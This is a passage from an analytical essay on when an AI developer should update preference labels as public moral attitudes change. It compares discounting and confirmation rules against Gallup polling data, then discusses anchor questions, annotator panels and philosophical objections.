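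| Half-life | Lag behind the trend | Error at the end of the swing | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.2 points | 7.5 points | 9.7 |
| 2 years | 4.3 points | 4.4 points | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 3.1 points | 9.6 |

The two errors are equal at a half-life of almost exactly two years, which also minimizes the larger error. Their sum barely changes between one year and three, so a developer who picks 18 or 30 months adds little total error. Nau describes a similar pattern in forecasting, where a range of settings often works about equally well.

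A longer half-life lowers the peak error from a swing but makes the error last longer, so it doesn't reduce the total harm. Summed over time, the error is equivalent to 15 points for one year, whatever the half-life. The developer is choosing between a model that is badly wrong for a short time and one that is slightly wrong for a long time.

How often the developer retrains matters less than the half-life. Retraining once a year instead of continuously adds half a year to the average age of the labels in use. If attitudes move 1.5 points a year, that adds 0.75 points of lag on average, and at most 1.5 points just before the next retraining.

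The balance point moves when the assumptions change, as these calculated figures show.

| Trend, points a year | Swing | Half-life at which the errors balance | Size of each error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 (US, gay relations before 2022) | 15 points, one year | 2.0 years | 4.4 points |
| 2.54 (Britain, homosexuality after 2009) | 15 points, one year | 1.5 years | 5.5 points |
| 0.34 (average US attitude) | 15 points, one year | 4.4 years | 2.2 points |
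| 1.5 | 5 points, one year | 1.1 years | 2.4 points |
| 0.34 | 5 points, one year | 2.5 years | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 15 points, three months | 1.1 years | 2.3 points |
| 1.5 | 15 points, two years | 2.7 years | 5.9 points |

A two-year half-life is therefore only a reasonable middle value. The 15-point swing came from a question about the state of the country. On gay relations, the largest one-year fall that later reversed in Gallup's polling was four points, which suggests a half-life nearer one year for fast-moving questions about particular acts.

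*The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, offers a way to sort issues before choosing a half-life for their labels. On some issues, American opinion moves back and forth and ends up, after fifty years, roughly where it began. On issues of cultural shift, it keeps moving in one direction. Old labels on the first group are as good as new ones, so a long half-life suits them, while the second group needs a short one. The sorting is based on past opinion, though, and an issue can change groups.

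### Four rules for adopting a change

Discounting is one of four rules that a developer might follow.

- **Adopt the latest reading.** The newest round of labels replaces everything before it.
- **Discount by age.** All labels count, with a half-life of, say, two years.
- **Adopt after confirmation.** The developer keeps the old value until several yearly rounds in a row agree that opinion has moved.
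- **Measure often, adopt slowly.** The developer takes readings every few months but changes the training target only when a shift has lasted.

Gallup's yearly readings can be used to test the first three rules. Each rule produces a value every May, and its miss is the distance between that value and the reading a year later. In this test, the confirmation rule keeps its current value until three May readings in a row are all at least seven points above it or all at least seven points below it, then adopts their average. Two of Gallup's moral readings must be at least seven points apart to differ by more than sampling error. The misses below are calculated from the full series in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026).

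| Rule | Average miss, gay relations (2001–2026) | Average miss, moral values "getting better" (2002–2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest reading | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Two-year half-life | 4.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Confirmation | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |

The simplest rule performs best, narrowly on the question where opinion swings back and forth and clearly on the one where it trends in one direction. Anyone arguing for waiting has to explain this result.

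Part of the explanation is that Gallup's readings are unusually good. They come from random samples questioned in the same month every year, so smoothing them mostly adds delay. Smoothing is more useful when the measurements are poor. With 20 new annotators a year, the share of labels favouring a view has a standard error of about 11 points, and adopting the latest batch means accepting that error. Smoothing with a two-year half-life would cut it to about 4.5 points but add about four points of lag, for a combined error of around six.

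The averages also hide large errors in single years. After May 2025, the latest-reading rule would have set the share of people who think moral values are improving at 29%, the two-year half-life at 21% and the confirmation rule at 14%. The next reading was 15%. The half-life rule's estimate fell between the other two because, as Nau explains, smoothing assumes that a fixed share of each surprise is a lasting change and the rest is a one-time event. With yearly readings, a two-year half-life treats 29% of every surprise as lasting.

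### What the confirmation rule accepts and rejects

The confirmation rule does try to tell surprises apart, and this is how it fares on four questions.

| Question and starting value | Adopted | Dropped | Open in May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gay relations acceptable (40% in 2001) | 48% in 2009, 60% in 2015 | 56% in 2011, 67% in 2018, 69% and 71% in 2021–22 | nothing |
| Same-sex marriage valid (42% in 2004) | 52% in 2013, 62% in 2017, 71% in 2023 | nothing | 65%, not yet far enough away to count |
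| Changing one's gender acceptable (46% in 2021) | nothing | nothing | 38%, first reading to count |
| Moral values "getting better" (24% in 2002) | 14% in 2006 | 22% in 2011 and 2015, 27% and 28% in 2020–21, 29% in 2025 | nothing |

The long rise on both questions about gay people passes the rule, while the optimism of 2025 fails it after one year. The 2022 peak on gay relations also fails, because the rise from 60% had lasted only two readings when the third, in 2023, fell to 64%. The adopted value is still 60%, two points from the latest reading.

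The rule has long delays. With a steady rise of 1.5 points a year, it leads to one adoption every six years, and the model is just over ten points behind before each. The actual gap between adoptions on gay relations was also six years. Chance can lengthen the delays. In 2012 the reading was 54%, one point below what the rule required, which postponed the second adoption from 2013 to 2015.

In return, the rule rarely triggers when opinion hasn't changed. In that case, a single reading will differ from an earlier one by seven points or more about 5% of the time, but three in a row will do so in the same direction only about 0.3% of the time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods for detecting changes in a stream of data, treats this tradeoff between false alarms and delay as the central problem of the field. A better method can shorten the delay for a given rate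 of false alarms, but it can't eliminate the tradeoff.

One weakness particular to this rule is that its result depends on when the developer starts. A developer who started in May 2022, when 71% accepted gay relations, would have seen 64% in three polls in a row and adopted that figure in May 2025. One who started in 2001 would still be using 60%. Although both applied the same rule to the same polls, only the first would conclude that acceptance had fallen.

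The rule also fails to correct errors smaller than seven points, however long they last. It set the value for "getting better" at 14% in 2006 and did not change it, even though the readings averaged 19% from 2009 to 2019.

The schedule cannot yet settle the most recent changes. It would need readings of 39% or lower in both 2027 and 2028 to adopt the fall in acceptance of changing one's gender. Three of the May 2026 falls, on birth control, cloning animals and having a baby outside marriage, are large enough to count when compared with the 2025 readings, but the earliest decision on them is also May 2028. A fall on same-sex marriage could not be adopted before May 2029. That delay matters because there is a growing push in some states to ban such marriages (Fortune, 2026).

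### Measuring often, adopting slowly

More frequent polling would shorten these delays while still requiring a change to last. Suppose a developer asks the same questions every three months, with samples like Gallup's, and compares averages of four readings. Each average has a margin of error of 2.5 points instead of 5, so the smallest gap that stands out from sampling error falls from 7 points to 3.5. If the developer adopts a change only when it is still there two years after it first stood out, a trend of 1.5 points a year leads to an update about every four and a half years, and the model is at most about seven points behind public opinion. A one-year swing doesn't lead to an update, because it has left the averages by the end of the two years.

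Frequent polls also detect short swings, such as the brief rise in optimism Gallup recorded in November 2004. A rule that used only the yearly May polls would have missed it, because they gave the same figure before and after. A developer who collected labels only that November would have had no reason to doubt them.

A developer can collect labels weekly and still adopt changes in moral attitudes slowly. Suppose the newest labels on some subject favour one view 68% of the time, and the adopted value is 62%. The developer can multiply the weight of each label for that view by 62/68, or 0.91, and the weight of each label against it by 38/32, or 1.19. The weighted labels then favour the view 62% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 0.75 to 0.49. The reward model is still trained on replies from the latest language model, but how strongly it favours the view changes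 only when the adopted value does. For this to work, the developer has to know which pairs of replies differ on the subject, which will be a matter of judgment for many ordinary requests.

### Anchor questions, a returning panel and an outside survey

All of this assumes that the readings change only when opinion does. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005), which draws on long experience with the General Social Survey, makes this its first law: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." For preference labels, the equivalent is a set of anchor pairs, requests with two fixed replies that annotators judge again in every round. The texts must stay the same even after the language model's writing style has changed, because judgments of new texts would reflect changes in the model's output as well as moral change.

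Keeping a measure constant is hard. Smith describes a country in an international survey that lost the last item of a scale because it copied the list onto shorter paper. The General Social Survey dropped the word "should" from its question on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and nobody noticed from 2006 until 2020. When Rosenfeld recalculated the trend using only the original wording, the estimated rate of change fell from 1.88 to 1.67 points a year.

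Changes in who does the judging can be just as misleading. Smith cites a Detroit study in which answers to an open question seemed to shift a great deal between 1955 and 1971. When the 1971 staff recoded the 1955 answers, the differences disappeared. A developer can run the same check by giving this year's annotators some of the pairs labelled three years ago.

The instructions for the anchor pairs should also stay fixed. If the company rewrites its guidelines, it can measure how much of any jump comes from the rewrite by having half the annotators judge the anchors under the old version and half under the new one for a round. The General Social Survey did something similar when it adopted a new occupational classification, coding occupations under both systems from 1988 to 1990.

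Anchor pairs eventually stop being useful. Smith's second law allows for changing the measure once the same words no longer measure the same thing. Gallup once asked Americans which city had the "gayest" night life, and an anchor pair with similarly dated language would no longer measure what it used to. An anchor pair also stops being useful when nearly everyone agrees on it. In both cases, the new pair should run alongside the old one for a few rounds before replacing it.

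The annotators should include a panel of people who return for at least three rounds, because the three-wave test needs a third answer to distinguish a lasting change from a short swing. A panel is also cheaper because it needs fewer people. Detecting a three-point change over two years takes about 2,100 people per round if each round uses different people, but only about 640 if the same people return and their answers correlate at 0.7. However, a panel only captures change that comes from people changing their minds, and about a tenth of the adult population turns over in six years. The developer therefore also needs new recruits each round, in proportion to the number of young people reaching adulthood.

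Panel members should judge some anchors twice in one sitting, to measure the noise floor on the day. If two answers to the same pair conflict a share c of the time, each annotator departs from their own usual view at a rate of

e = (1 − √(1 − 2c)) / 2

and the developer can recover the real share of support from the observed one:

real share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 32% of repeated answers conflict, e is 20%, and an observed share of 62.6% corresponds to a real share of 71%. Annotators who remember their first answer will seem steadier than they are, so the repeated questions should appear in a new order and layout, as in the kidney experiment. Repeated questioning can also change how people judge, which is another reason to recruit new annotators.

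As a last check, annotators can also answer a few questions copied word for word from Gallup or the General Social Survey, so the developer can compare their answers directly with the public's. Comparing the anchor pairs with the outside survey can produce three informative results.

| Anchor pairs | Outside survey | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move | moves the same way | public opinion has changed |
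| move | steady | the annotators or their instructions have changed |
| steady | moves | the pairs don't capture the attitude, or the guidelines fix the answer |

One outside survey isn't enough to separate lasting change from short swings. Support for same-sex marriage in the General Social Survey fell from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4% in 2021, but between those years the survey restored the missing word and switched from in-person interviews to the web and telephone. Rosenfeld doesn't think the wording alone explains the drop. Gallup's figure rose from 67% to 70% over the same years.

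Outsiders could not run any of these checks on today's models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### Objections to using persistence as the test

Waiting to confirm a change in attitudes can harm people when the old norm is unjust. Under the confirmation rule, a reward model would have treated same-sex marriage as a 42% position until May 2013, two years after Gallup first found majority support, and the delay would have harmed users in same-sex couples. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem mathematically. In their model, an assistant that holds on to a user's past values also pulls the user back towards them. With their default settings, which are assumptions rather than estimates from real users, a single user with such an assistant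 ends up twice as far behind a changing environment as a user without one.

Waiting to see whether a change in attitudes lasts can hurt a minority, so the best response is that some protections should not depend on polls. A developer can require its models to treat all users with respect and use labels only for contested questions. It could also adopt changes faster when delay hurts a minority, but identifying those changes takes the kind of moral judgment that a rule based on persistence was supposed to avoid.

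A lasting change may also be for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model assumes society is moving in the right direction, and that older preferences may protect people against harmful shifts such as the erosion of human rights. *Moral Change or Noise?* leaves open whether an AI system should align with a person's earlier or later preference. How long a change lasts can't settle that, because a bad norm can last for centuries. But it can serve as a first filter, so that unconfirmed changes never reach the model and confirmed ones go to people who must decide whether to adopt them and publish their reasons. This gives the company more power over the model's morals, which many critics would dislike even more than delay.

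The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, argues that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves, rather than choosing between earlier and later values. Discounting labels by age does this for past and present values but gives future ones no weight. The analogy is imperfect because the members of a public change. Some members of the earlier public have died, and some current members were in primary school when the oldest labels were made.

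It is also unclear whether a model should follow majority opinion at all. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and others argue that annotators' choices are judgments of whether a reply is good of its kind, by the standards of a particular context, rather than preferences. On this view, a swing in a poll is no reason to retrain a model. The national figure may also describe few people. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, differs by 50 points between Republicans and Democrats. Tomašev and colleagues show that pulling two groups with opposite values towards their average leaves both with values that suit neither.

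If the critics are right, the survey shouldn't be used as a target, but it can still be used to measure attitudes. Standards for a good reply to a question like "What is a family?" also change, so a confirmed shift in public attitudes is a reason to check whether the standards in the guidelines are out of date. Reporting the anchor results by group can also show when two groups are moving apart while the average stays steady.

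A written specification may work better than any schedule for refreshing labels, because people can inspect its principles and a company can revise them in a day. Tomašev and colleagues add that a document that relies more on judgment than on fixed rules should cope better with new circumstances. But in an extension of their model, values set by the developer draw every subculture towards one standard, even when people have little influence on each other. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a static specification is insufficient and that updating it faster is no remedy, because each update still aims at a fixed formal target. It argues that the framework through which a system understands values must also be open to revision.

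Both approaches leave open when to revise. A company with a written specification still needs evidence that a principle is out of date, and anchor questions can provide it. Anchor questions can't supply a moral idea that nobody had when the developer wrote them, which is the main concern of *The Specification Trap*.

The hardest problem with using persistence as the test for an update is that the model may itself make opinions persist. If chatbots slow the change in their users' values, old opinions will last longer, and a rule that waits for new opinions to last will wait longer too. Tomašev and colleagues consider a society whose institutions follow public opinion while an outside force, such as new technology, pushes for change. If institutions and people adapt equally fast, their formula has society changing at half the speed of the outside force when the assistant has no influence. It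 changes at a third of that speed when the assistant's influence equals its learning rate, and at a twelfth when the influence stays the same but the assistant learns ten times more slowly. A developer following this rule would see steady readings every quarter and conclude that nothing needed updating.
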